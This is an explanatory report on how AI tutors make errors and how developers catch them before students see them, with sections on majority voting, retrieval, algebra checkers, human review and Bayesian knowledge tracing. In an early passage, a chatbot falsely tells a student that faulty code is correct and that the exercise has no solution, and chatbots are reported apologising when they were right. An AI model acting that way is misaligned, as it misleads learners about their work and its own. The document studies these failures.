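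Learners may stay stuck even when they can see that something is wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) followed beginners who used a chatbot built on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, for a programming exercise chosen because the model would get it wrong. Automated tests of the students' code immediately showed that the chatbot was wrong. But after several failed attempts, the chatbot told one student that the faulty code was already correct and that the exercise had no solution. Another student had to decide whether to trust an error message they couldn't understand or the chatbot, which insisted it had fixed the problem.

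Finally, the experiments measured different things. Li's figures come from practice problems that people solved with the chatbot at hand, so a person who copied a wrong reply lost the point whether or not the false idea stayed with them. Kumar and Steinbach tested people after practice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) shows how strongly a wrong reply can affect assisted answers. On hard questions, people answered correctly 67.2% of the time when the model was right and 21.8% when it was wrong. They were also faster and more confident when it was wrong, although the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help. The gap is about as large as Li's, and nobody in that experiment was trying to learn. Li's practice scores are therefore good evidence that learners believe a chatbot's errors, but weaker evidence of how long the false ideas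 last.

Some teaching uses mistakes deliberately. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite research in which students who studied and corrected wrong solutions understood the ideas better than students who saw only correct ones. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026), a work in progress, describes a programming partner with a mode that makes mistakes on purpose so that learners have to reason. Students of a hallucinating tutor, unlike those asked to correct a solution, don't know that they are looking at a mistake. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) reports that the developers considered whether a tutor's accidental errors might teach critical thinking, but decided to minimise them.

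### Warnings, expressed doubt and apologies

If errors that learners don't notice hurt them, a tutor could warn them that it makes mistakes, but the evidence on such general warnings is mixed. Nagashima and colleagues tested one on 252 seventh-graders at a school in Tokyo who were practising systems of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox. Some students read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The warned students asked for more hints (1.09 per step, compared with 0.75) but made about as many errors and took about as long. The hints were prewritten and correct, so the experiment did not test whether a warning helps students catch errors. It also has no result on learning, because cancelled classes kept many students from taking the final test.

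Outside tutoring, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who had been warned picked up less of an AI's bias in a classification task. Of those warned, 93% said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who had not been warned. *Interacting with fallible AI* tested a stronger instruction, to stay sceptical and check every piece of advice. Only one of its four experiments showed a benefit, and overall the instruction did not change performance.

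*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to a chatbot's replies. Shorter replies helped learners catch errors of logic, probably because the errors were easier to spot in less text, but learners did not consult other sources more. When the chatbot expressed doubt in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners stopped relying on the chatbot, and the researchers conclude that designers must find other ways to keep these learners working.

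An expression of doubt helps Ines decide which replies to check only if it appears more often on wrong replies than on right ones. Jake Hofman, who worked with Kumar and colleagues, has described an experiment with such a signal, in which people used GPT-3.5 to compare cars. They hardly noticed when it gave a wrong number until the researchers highlighted the parts of the reply in which the model had low confidence. The highlighting greatly reduced people's reliance on wrong information and left the other measures unchanged. Looking up facts about cars is easier than following an algebra explanation, so the method still needs to be tested with learners.

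A tutor can also make students more forgiving by admitting its errors. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, gave 27 programming students one session with a tutor labelled human and one with a tutor labelled AI, although the same person wrote the replies in both. Students played down the tutor's mistakes, especially when the tutor acknowledged and corrected them. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) examined students' ChatGPT logs and found that the chatbot's apologies were the strongest predictor of continued use, while statements about its limits predicted less use. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare types of apology and found that they generally preferred ones that explained the mistake, but had no clear preference when the mistake was an invented fact.

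None of these three works measured learning. Continuing to use a chatbot after it apologises could even harm a student who keeps trusting an unreliable tutor. The tests by Kasneci and Kasneci showed that a chatbot may also apologise when it was right, so Ines can't treat "I apologise, you're right" as evidence about algebra. An admission helps her if the chatbot names the false statement, corrects it and has her redo the step that depended on it.

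### How much error is tolerable

Catching 15% of errors protects a student very little. If 1% of replies contain an error, it only lowers her chance of being misled at least once in 40 replies from 33% to 29%.

The numbers for a class of 30 students, each reading 40 replies, are easier to weigh:

| Share of replies with an error | Errors among 1,200 replies | Errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
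| 7% | 84 | about 71 |
| 1% | 12 | about 10 |
| 0.14% | fewer than 2 | about 1 |

The last row uses the error rate from a British classroom trial with human supervisors, in which an audit found five factual errors in 3,617 messages (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025).

A teacher might weigh these errors against the benefit of correct replies. Suppose a correct reply raises a student's chance of solving a problem by 10 percentage points over working alone, and a wrong one leaves her 35 points worse off than a correct one, as in Li's experiment. On average, the tutor would then do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 29% of its replies were wrong (10 divided by 35). But this average counts one student's solved exercise as making up for another's wrong idea, and the losses fall mostly on those who know least. It also ignores the later lessons that build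 on the wrong idea. The 10 points are also an assumption, and if correct replies help less than that, the break-even error rate is lower.

The experiments don't establish a threshold, because Steinbach and colleagues tested no error rates between 0% and 50%, and the harm at 1% or 7% is unknown. They do support different limits for different uses. A tutor that explains a new concept to beginners who have no answer key needs an error rate well below 1% or a teacher who reads its replies. In revision exercises where separate software shows the correct answer, a few arithmetic slips in a hundred explanations are probably tolerable. The limit should be strictest for telling students that their mistakes are correct, because a student who has just been told she is right has no reason to check.

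## Keeping wrong answers away from students

Students notice so few of a tutor's errors that its developers have to stop most of them before students see the reply. The easiest remedies change what the language model reads or how often the software queries it. Harder ones have other software or a person, rather than the model, judge student work.

### Putting a checked solution in the prompt

When Ines opens her equation, the software can add a teacher-checked worked solution to the model's context window. The model then doesn't have to solve the problem, and its reply is more likely to agree with the solution. Besides the answer, x = 1, the prompt should give the steps, other valid methods and the usual mistakes, such as getting 6x + 4 by multiplying only the first term.

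Keeping wrong answers away from students mainly takes teachers' time. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) cites estimates that writing hints for one mathematics problem and entering them in a simple tutoring program takes 11 to 25 minutes. In the study, ChatGPT wrote the solutions, and checking each one took about 38 seconds. For 500 problems, writing and entering the hints would take roughly 90 to 210 hours. Checking ChatGPT's solutions would take about 5 hours, plus the time to replace those that fail the check.

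Newer models do benefit from a checked solution. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models' marks came closer to those of human markers when the prompt included the official solution, but moved further away when it included a false one, because the models deferred to it instead of checking the physics. The answers came from GPT-3.5 rather than from students, so the size of these effects may differ in a classroom, but one mistake in an answer key could mislead every student who attempts that problem. In the Munich exam, even a rounded figure in the lecturers' solution led GPT-4 to reject correct answers.

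The remedy works best when a question has a definite answer. When Yeadon and colleagues also had the models mark 55 scripts of physics essays, the models and the human markers hardly agreed on which scripts were better, even when the prompt included sample essays with their marks.

A model can also misread a student's work even when it has the correct solution. In Munich, GPT-4 still made mistakes with the lecturers' solutions in its prompt, and Srivatsa and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o the correct solution helped it only modestly in locating a student's first wrong step.

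A prompt that contains only one solution can also lead the tutor to discourage other valid methods. A classmate of Ines might add 2 to both sides first, get 3(2x + 4) = 18, and divide by 3. If the prompt shows only multiplying out the bracket, the tutor may steer the classmate away from this shorter method. *MUSE* (2026) tested tutors on programming problems with several correct solutions. When students proposed a correct approach, four open models supported it in only 34% to 59% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it asked a question before giving advice. Including only one reference solution in the prompt will probably lower these rates.

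Any tutor that works through a fixed set of problems should have checked solutions. They do nothing for problems that students bring themselves.

### Asking several times and taking the majority answer

Software can also put the same question to the model several times and keep the most common answer, a method called self-consistency or majority voting. Suppose each attempt has a 70% chance of being right and the software makes five attempts. At least three of them must be right for a correct majority:

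- all five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- exactly three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309

These add up to 0.837, so the majority is correct about 84% of the time. With eleven attempts, the figure rises to 92%.

The calculation assumes that the attempts fail independently, but the same model makes all five from the same prompt, so if it gets a question wrong once, it will often get it wrong again. Voting helps on questions that the model usually gets right and hurts on questions that it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, which still averages 70%. Five votes raise the easy half to almost 100% and lower the hard half to 41%, so the overall figure stays at about 70%.

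Pardos and Bhandari showed how well voting could work on an early model. They gave about 75 textbook problems to the December 2022 version of ChatGPT 3.5 and collected ten answers to each. Six undergraduates then checked the solutions.

| Course | Problems | Error rate of single answers | Error rate after voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
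| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

In algebra, the model's mistakes varied from one attempt to the next, so the right answer usually got the most votes. In an example from KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, ChatGPT gave three different answers to one problem but was right in seven of ten attempts. In statistics, a wrong answer got the most votes on about three of the 24 problems. These rates are rough because each course had so few problems.

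Pardos and Bhandari also tested whether people learned from the solutions. They recruited 274 adults online and randomly assigned them to ChatGPT's solutions, hints written by student tutors, or no hints. Scores rose by 17 percentage points with ChatGPT's solutions, 12 with the tutors' hints and 2 with no hints. The difference between ChatGPT and the tutors could easily be due to chance, and the ChatGPT group had more room to improve because it started lower (44% against 53%). Most importantly, the researchers had removed every question that ChatGPT got wrong, so the experiment measured only what people learn from its correct solutions and offers no evidence that an unchecked tutor is safe.

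Voting probably helps less with the models of 2026. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), voting originally added 17.9 points to a model's score on a standard set of school word problems, but the gain shrinks as single attempts become more accurate. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, over almost 75,000 attempts. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match, and the set of problems on which a vote could change the outcome was 2.7 times smaller. Five matching answers from a reasoning model are therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct than they were in 2023.

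Voting can reduce accuracy on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), small models answered difficult science questions, and on most of those questions a vote over 64 attempts was less accurate than a single attempt. The researchers could not use the level of agreement among a few attempts to tell which questions to vote on.

Using different models doesn't make the errors independent either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting did not always select its answer. Multiple-choice questions probably exaggerate the overlap, because they offer only a few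 wrong options.

Some builders also have a model review the winning answer and possibly replace it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting separately how many wrong answers this step corrects and how many right answers it replaces with wrong ones. Otherwise a small overall gain in accuracy can hide many cases in which the review gave a student a wrong answer instead of a right one.

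Voting also compares only final answers. It can't check an explanation of why the 4 needs multiplying too, and the winning solution may reach x = 1 through a faulty step. Voting is most useful for preparing short-answer problems before a course begins, when the software can send every problem with a split vote to a teacher. The teacher should still check a sample of the problems with unanimous votes.

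### Retrieving passages from course material

A tutor that accepts any question needs a source that covers more than its prepared problems. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software divides the textbook or lecture notes into passages, finds those most similar to the student's question and adds them to the prompt, so nobody has to write material for each question.

In *Examining the Influence of Varied Levels of Domain Knowledge Base Inclusion* (2024), Castleman and Turkcan tested whether GPT-4 assesses students' answers more accurately when given more lesson material. Four students each answered nine questions about a lecture on the history of artificial intelligence, some of them deliberately badly. GPT-4's assessments were accurate 67% of the time with only the lesson's title, 77% with a description a few sentences long, and 74% with retrieved lecture text. Two human experts reached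 87%. With about 36 answers, the difference between 77% and 74% is roughly one answer, so the test is too small to show whether retrieving lecture text helps more than a short description.

Another 2024 study, involving Rori, a WhatsApp mathematics tutor for middle-school students mainly in West Africa, shows how retrieval can go wrong. The researchers took 51 questions from an online mathematics forum and used software to find the most similar section of a prealgebra textbook for each. Only a third of these sections were even partly relevant to the question. GPT-3.5 then wrote three replies to each question: one without the section, one with an instruction to use the section if it was relevant, and one with an instruction to refer to it regardless. Nine educators and designers of teaching software preferred the replies that used the section only if it was relevant. They ranked the replies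 that had to refer to it no higher than those written without it. The rankings measured preference, so the study doesn't establish which replies were more often correct.

The same researchers also tested GPT-3.5 with more than 8,000 of Rori's students, in 8,755 conversations between February and May 2024. An automated filter and the researchers' own monitoring found no objectionable messages from the model. But the conversations were about the idea that ability grows with practice, included hardly any mathematics, and didn't use retrieval. The test shows that a short, tightly scripted conversation can be kept free of offensive content, but not that the model's answers would be accurate.

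Giving the software the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct reply. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for a calculus course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Students post questions beside the paragraph or exercise they are asking about, so the software doesn't have to search for the passage. The researchers also trained the small open model behind it on more than 2,000 past questions and answers from the course. Five calculus instructors still rated only 75% of its answers to 150 test questions fully correct.

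Retrieval can supply a missing fact, but it doesn't check reasoning. A textbook section on multiplying out brackets repeats what a current model already learned in training, and the model still has to detect that Ines wrote 4 where she needed 12. Retrieval also can't supply a fact that the course material leaves out, and it will pass on any errors in that material. It is useful for facts that are specific to a course or that a model is likely to get wrong, such as the instructor's definitions, a local law or the events in an assigned book. Showing students the retrieved passage beside the reply also lets them check the reply against it.

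### Checking steps with a calculator, algebra program or code

Ordinary software can check algebra exactly. An algebra program can solve each line of Ines's work separately:

| Ines's line | Solution |
|---|---|
| 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 | x = 1 |
| 6x + 4 − 2 = 16 | x = 7/3 |
| 6x + 2 = 16 | x = 7/3 |
| 6x = 14 | x = 7/3 |
| x = 7/3 | x = 7/3 |

The solution changes only between the first and second lines, so Ines made her mistake when she multiplied out the bracket, and her later steps follow correctly. The software can give the model this result and ask it only to write a hint.

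*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) recommends the same division of work for programming, in which software compiles, runs and tests the student's code and the model only describes the results. *LeanTutor* (2026) extends the idea to mathematical proofs. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and passes Lean's output to the model that writes the feedback.

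Such a check would have prevented an error that Jill Barshay, who wrote the KQED article for The Hechinger Report, encountered when she tried Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot. The chatbot rejected her correct answer to a problem on negative exponents and accepted it only after she had typed it three times. An algebra program would have found immediately that her answer equalled the stored one.

The tutor's software should run the check on every line. Many models can call a calculator or run code, but they may guess instead. The software should also show the verdict directly to the student, for example "This line does not follow from the one above", because a model can contradict a result in its prompt.

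These checks have blind spots:

- If Ines skips from the first line to x = 1, the program accepts it, whether she worked it out or copied it.
- A valid line passes even if she used a false rule to get it.
- In a word problem, the program can confirm that each line follows from the one before, but it can't tell whether the first equation fits the story.
- Tests of a program detect only the faults that they cover.
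- If students submit photographs or ordinary sentences, a model usually has to convert their work into symbols first, and it may misread a 4 as a 9 or silently correct the student's mistake.

Showing students the converted version and asking them to confirm it would catch many of these misreadings.

Checking the model's answers with software is usually the best remedy for the money in arithmetic, school algebra, statistical calculations and programming. The software already exists, much of it is free, and it doesn't share the model's errors. It offers little help with essays or with questions about why a method works.

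### Letting a rule-based tutor judge the steps

An algebra program can detect that Ines's second line is wrong, but it doesn't identify the misconception. An intelligent tutoring system such as Cognitive Tutor can identify it because its domain model includes a rule for multiplying only the first term. The system can check the step, identify the mistake and choose the hint, while the language model words the hint and answers Ines's questions about it.

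*Aurora* (2026) describes a university course-advising system that works this way. Rules about prerequisites and credit limits determine which courses a student may take, and a language model writes the advice. In simulated tests, the system did better than a language model alone on all the main advising tasks, but its developers had not yet tried it with real students. It is also easier to write rules for picking courses that satisfy the regulations than for judging a student's reasoning.

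The biggest obstacle is the time it takes to write the rules, estimated for older tutors at 50 to 300 hours per hour of instruction. Gaps in the rules also become more dangerous when a language model talks to the student, because it may write a persuasive explanation of why an unusual but correct step is wrong. When a step matches neither a correct rule nor a known mistake, the software should therefore mark the step as undecided for the model, and the tutor should ask the student to explain it.

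Multiple-choice questions offer a simpler way to identify a student's misconception. Eedi, a British mathematics platform, has more than 60,000 questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones. Its question writers wrote each wrong answer to match a specific misconception, so the software can look up the likely misconception from the student's choice. The method can't follow a student's working, and the student may guess, but it gives a language model a reliable starting point.

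A school that already has a rule-based tutor gains most from this remedy, because the rules, which are the expensive part, are already written, and the language model adds the conversation that the older program lacked. Building new rules makes sense only for material that many students will study for years.

### Having a person review replies before students see them

Google and Eedi combined Eedi's questions with human review in a British classroom trial that found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The trial, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five secondary schools. The model was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with further training for teaching.

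The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a prewritten hint whenever they got the first question of a unit wrong. The other 74 students got a chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random whether a human tutor worked alone or LearnLM drafted the messages for a human tutor to review. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each draft, and they had to be willing to send the final message as their own. The screen didn't show students which kind of chat they were in.

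LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer, an explanation of the correct answer and the misconception behind the mistake. The tutors approved 74.4% of its drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those where they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji. Of the edits, 44% changed the pace, typically because LearnLM kept questioning a student who already had the answer. Another 34% made a message clearer or more accurate, and about 20% changed its tone.

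Checked material did not prevent the five errors. LearnLM attributed a wrong highest common factor of 6 and 9 to a student, inserted a Chinese word, asked for three numbers when there were two, and twice misstated the option a student had picked. The published sample prompt contains the student's first choice but not the text of the other options. If all the prompts were like this, LearnLM had to guess what the student meant by "C" or "D", and adding the text of all four options would be an easy fix.

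Five errors is a minimum. After the trial, the tutors reviewed only the drafts they had edited or replaced, so the count excludes any error they approved without noticing. If 1% of the 2,691 unchanged drafts contained an error, there would be about 27 more, and the overall rate would be 0.9% instead of 0.14%.

Students who chatted with a tutor did better than those who got a written hint, and LearnLM under supervision did at least as well as human tutors alone:

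| Share of students who, after a mistake, … | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| solved the same question on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| solved that question or a similar one | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| solved the first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The question on the next topic is the best test of learning, because students answered it without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors on that question was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at about 94%. Getting a multiple-choice question right on a second try, straight after a conversation about it, is much weaker evidence, since a student who rules out the first answer has a one-in-three chance of guessing right.

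The comparison of supervised LearnLM with human tutors is fairer than the comparison of either with written hints. Students who cancelled a chat before the first message got a hint instead, and the researchers counted them in the hint group. These students may be less willing to work, which would make hints look less effective than they are.

The trial also can't show long-term effects, because the same students switched between human tutors and LearnLM, and the researchers checked the next topic only if the student reached it on the same day. Some tutors said they had picked up questioning techniques from LearnLM, which may have improved their own chats and narrowed the gap. The two organisations that ran the trial also own the model and the platform. Most importantly for a school without tutors, a qualified teacher approved every message, so the learning results don't apply to LearnLM on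 its own.

Having a tutor review every message before it is sent is expensive. In an informal simulation after the trial, tutors playing their usual role handled about 35 chats an hour alone and 41 with LearnLM's drafts. The researchers estimated that, at the usual British rate for online tutors, a chat cost £1.00 without LearnLM and £0.86 with it. The model cost less than a penny a chat. Reviewing every message saved only about 14% of the cost of human tutoring, so a school that can't afford human tutors probably can't afford this kind of review either.

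Reviewing replies after students have seen them takes less work, but students can use a bad reply before the instructor removes it. In the EPFL course, the assistant answered forum questions almost immediately, and the instructor usually reviewed its replies within 24 hours. By late November 2025 students had asked 569 questions. The instructor endorsed 26% of the replies unchanged, added a comment to 28%, edited about 1% and deleted 45%. Most of the deleted replies were too complicated or answered a question the student hadn't meant to ask, rather than being factually wrong. Of 105 students who answered a survey, 39% trusted the assistant enough to use its answers without always checking them. The instructors who had tested the assistant warned that its mistakes were usually subtle.

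A language model could do the reviewing instead, and *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) proposes a framework for this. The EPFL researchers' results suggest that such a reviewer would miss many errors. They had o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, grade the same 150 test answers as the instructors. The instructors judged about 13% of the answers incorrect, and o4-mini rated almost a third of those fully correct. An automated reviewer can remove some bad replies before students see them, but it can't replace the teacher for material where a mistake would do lasting harm.

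Full human review makes most sense for a limited period, such as the first weeks of a new tutor or the first lessons on a difficult concept. The corrections show which prompts lack information, as the two misstated options did in the Eedi trial. Once errors become rare, teachers can check a random sample of replies instead, including ones that an earlier reviewer approved, and return to full review whenever the school changes the model or the course.

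## Calculating what a student knows

A tutor that never makes a false statement can still set Ines the wrong problem if it has no estimate of what she can already do. Programs such as Cognitive Tutor make this estimate with knowledge tracing, which uses arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

### Drawing up the list of skills

The calculation starts from a list of the skills a subject requires. A skill here is something a student has learned that affects how well she does on a group of related tasks. Ines's way of solving 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 takes at least four: multiplying out a bracket, combining numbers, subtracting from both sides and dividing both sides. Developers have to link every question, or preferably every step, to skills on the list, because an answer changes only the estimates for the skills linked to it.

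Traditionally, specialists draw up the list of skills by interviewing people or asking them to think aloud while they solve problems. Experts overlook some of what beginners find hard, as Liu and Koedinger (2017) also note in *Closing the loop*, but records of student work can reveal what they missed. For each skill, developers plot the share of students who make a mistake the first time they need it, the second time, and so on. If students are learning a single skill, the curve should fall.

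*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes an algebra lesson in which students had to write an expression for the height of an object thrown into the air. Mistakes became rarer over the first three problems, then jumped at the fourth. The first three problems needed expressions such as −16x² + 640x, but the next three also had a constant term. The developers had listed one skill, but students had to learn two.

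### Bayesian knowledge tracing

Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed the standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, for a programming tutor in the early 1990s. It treats a student as either knowing a skill or not knowing it. Nobody can observe which is true, so the program stores a probability and uses four numbers to connect it to the student's answers:

- **Initial knowledge** is the chance that the student knows the skill before the first question.
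- **Learning (T)** is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill learns it while working on one question.
- **Slip (S)** is the chance that a student who knows the skill makes a mistake anyway.
- **Guess (G)** is the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the answer right.

For multiplying out brackets, suppose these numbers are 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20. Of 100 students at Ines's starting point, 30 would know the skill, and 27 of them would get the first question right, because one in ten slips. The other 70 wouldn't know it, but 14 of them would guess correctly. That makes 41 right answers, so Ines's predicted chance of a right answer is 0.41.

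If she answers correctly, she is like one of those 41 students, 27 of whom know the skill, so the probability that she knew it is 27/41, or 0.66. She may also have learned it from the question. Adding a tenth of the remaining 0.34 brings the estimate to 0.69.

The same reasoning gives general formulas, in which L is the estimate before the answer and K is the estimate after the answer but before any learning:

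- Predicted chance of a right answer = L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G
- After a right answer, K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]
- After a wrong answer, K = L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]
- New estimate = K + (1 − K)T

### Ines's five answers

Suppose Ines answers five questions on brackets and gets only the second one wrong.

| Question | Predicted chance of a right answer | Her answer | Estimate before learning (K) | New estimate |
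|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | right | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.68 | wrong | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.41 | right | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.68 | right | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.84 | right | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The wrong answer brings the estimate back to about 0.30, where it was before her first right answer. She then needs three right answers in a row to pass 0.95, the level at which Corbett and Anderson's tutor counts a skill as mastered. If she had answered the second question correctly, she would have passed 0.95 with a right answer to the third.

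A mistake lowers the estimate much less when the estimate is already high. If Ines got a sixth question wrong, her estimate would fall only from 0.98 to 0.89, because someone who has almost certainly learned the skill has probably just slipped. If she had made the same mistake in all of her first four problems, her estimate would be 0.11. The chance that the fourth mistake was a slip would be under 2%, so a chatbot with access to that number would have good reason not to tell her "Just a small slip!"

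Developers can check the whole calculation by comparing the predicted chance of a right answer with students' actual results. About 84% of students whose records look like Ines's after four questions should get the next one right. If only 60% do, something is wrong with the four numbers or with the skill list.

### Choosing the four numbers and the threshold

Developers estimate the four numbers separately for each skill, using the records of earlier students. *Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) reports a correlation of 0.47 between predicted and actual accuracy when every skill had the same four numbers. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement. After Corbett and Anderson revised the skill list and gave each skill its own numbers, the correlation was 0.71 for a new class of 25 students.

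These settings affect how much practice a student gets. Liu and Koedinger's geometry tutor used an initial knowledge of 0, a learning chance of 0.03, and slip and guess chances of 0.20. With those settings, a student needs six right answers in a row for the estimate to pass 0.95, twice as many as Ines needs.

The threshold is also a choice. At 0.95, at most about one in twenty students who stop practising still lacks the skill, provided the four numbers are right. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes software that simulates students, counts a skill as mastered at 0.70. After a single right answer, Ines's estimate was less than 0.01 below that. A low threshold may be good enough for choosing between two hints, but it is risky for deciding that she never needs to practise brackets again.

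Practising up to a threshold can improve results. In a study that Corbett and colleagues describe, 25 programming students practised until the estimate for every skill reached 0.95, while 21 others did only the 38 required problems. In the first group, 56% earned an A (90% correct on the tests), compared with 24% in the second. But the first group also did 29 extra problems on average, so the study can't separate the benefit of the estimates from the benefit of more practice.

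Students used Corbett and colleagues' mathematics tutors for only about 25 to 45 hours a year, so the software moved them to the next section after a maximum number of problems, even if they hadn't mastered the skills in the current one. At one Pittsburgh high school, an average of only 18% of students mastered every skill in a section. A tutor with such a limit should record which skills still have low estimates and return to them later.

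The estimates also tend to be too high. Students who had reached the threshold averaged 83% on the programming tests, while the model had predicted about 90%. Follow-up studies found no sign that forgetting or low motivation explained the gap. Corbett and colleagues argue that some students learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as choosing whichever operation the on-screen progress display had not yet ticked off. When the researchers added feedback explaining the underlying concepts, students who received it needed about as many problems to reach 0.95 as students who did not, but they scored 96% on the relevant test, compared with 86% for the others.

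### When the skill list is wrong

The formulas produce a plausible number for any list of skills, including a bad one. Suppose a developer lists "solving linear equations" as a single skill, and Ines alternates between equations without brackets, which she always gets right, and equations with brackets, which she always gets wrong. Her estimate will swing between 0.69 and 0.30 for as long as she practises. The arithmetic is correct, but neither number shows that she has fully learned one skill and not started on the other. Adak and colleagues make the general point that a wrong or overly coarse list yields estimates that are consistent with each other but educationally wrong.

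A coarse list can also end practice too early. In the lesson on thrown objects, students had to put a given time into their expression twice in each problem, and the second time they could repeat what they had just done. Corbett and colleagues estimated the chance of learning at 0.44 per use when they treated both uses as one skill, and at 0.22 when they counted only the first use in each problem. With Ines's other numbers unchanged, a student would pass 0.95 after two right answers at the higher estimate and three at the lower one.

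Linking the right skills to the wrong evidence does similar damage. Ines's final answer of x = 7/3 is wrong, but she divided both sides correctly. If the software marks every skill in the problem wrong, an estimate of 0.92 for that skill would fall to 0.63. *Using LLMs for Knowledge Component-level Correctness Labeling in Open-ended Coding Problems* (2026) compared the two ways of marking on students' programs. When a language model marked each skill separately, errors generally fell with practice, as they should. When every skill received the mark for the whole problem, errors fell at first, then levelled off and finally rose sharply.

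Language models can also draft the list of skills, but somebody has to check it. Wang, Lin and Koedinger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Identifying Knowledge Components*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, name the skill behind each of 646 multiple-choice questions from a master's course. The model produced 569 skills, while teachers had used 101. The names often differed only in wording, so two questions on random assignment ended up under different skills. With little more than one question per skill, a student's answers rarely give enough evidence to judge any one skill. Merging skills with similar names reduced the list to 428 and improved its predictions of student answers, though the teachers' list still predicted them better. The differences in prediction error were small (0.4285 for the model's original list, 0.4259 after merging and 0.4206 for the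 teachers' list), and a stronger model might do better.

It is safer to have software start from a list of skills written by people, try splitting and merging them, and keep the version that best predicts students' answers. One such search identified the difficulty mentioned earlier, finding a circle's radius from its area. Liu and Koedinger then randomly assigned 115 high-school students to two versions of a geometry tutor, one of which tracked these reversed problems, where students work back from an area to a length, as separate skills for circles and squares. Students using that version did about 13 of these problems instead of 6 and scored 85% on the final test, compared with 73% for the others, a gap of 0.47 standard deviations.

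The better list probably explains only part of the 12-point gap. The new version also had improved hints for square roots, and its students had scored slightly higher before they started. Adjusting for those earlier scores reduces the gap to about 9 points. The analysis also left out 16 of the 58 students assigned to the new version, but only 8 of the 57 assigned to the old one, because they missed a test or never used the tutor.

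### Deep knowledge tracing

The Bayesian method estimates each skill separately, so Ines's work on brackets has no effect on its estimate of her skill at graphing lines. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) instead used a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a numerical summary forward. The summary of each student was 200 numbers long.

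Suppose a platform has 69 types of exercise. Each answer enters the network as a list of 138 zeros and ones, with a single 1 to mark which exercise the student answered and whether she got it right. The network combines this list with the previous summary to make a new one, from which it calculates 69 probabilities, one for each type of exercise. In the simplest version, the calculation is:

- New summary: hₜ = tanh(A·xₜ + B·hₜ₋₁ + c)
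- Probabilities: yₜ = σ(D·hₜ + e)

Here xₜ is the latest answer, hₜ₋₁ is the old summary, and A, B, c, D and e are tables of weights. The function tanh keeps the summary's values between −1 and 1, and σ keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. During training, the software adjusts the weights to make the probabilities match what students in the recorded data did next as closely as possible.

Piech and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC, the chance that a model had given a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct beforehand than a randomly chosen wrong answer. Random guessing scores 0.5. On 1.4 million answers from 47,495 Khan Academy students, a more elaborate recurrent network scored 0.85 and the Bayesian method 0.68. Predicting from each exercise's average success rate alone scored 0.63, so the Bayesian method gained little from knowing the student's history.

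Another advantage of the network is that it doesn't need an expert's list of skills. Piech and colleagues trained it on simulated students without labels showing which exercises tested the same concept, and they could still recover the correct groups from its predictions. They also used it to choose the exercise sequences with the highest predicted scores. But they tested those sequences on students simulated by the same network, so the results offer no evidence about real learners.

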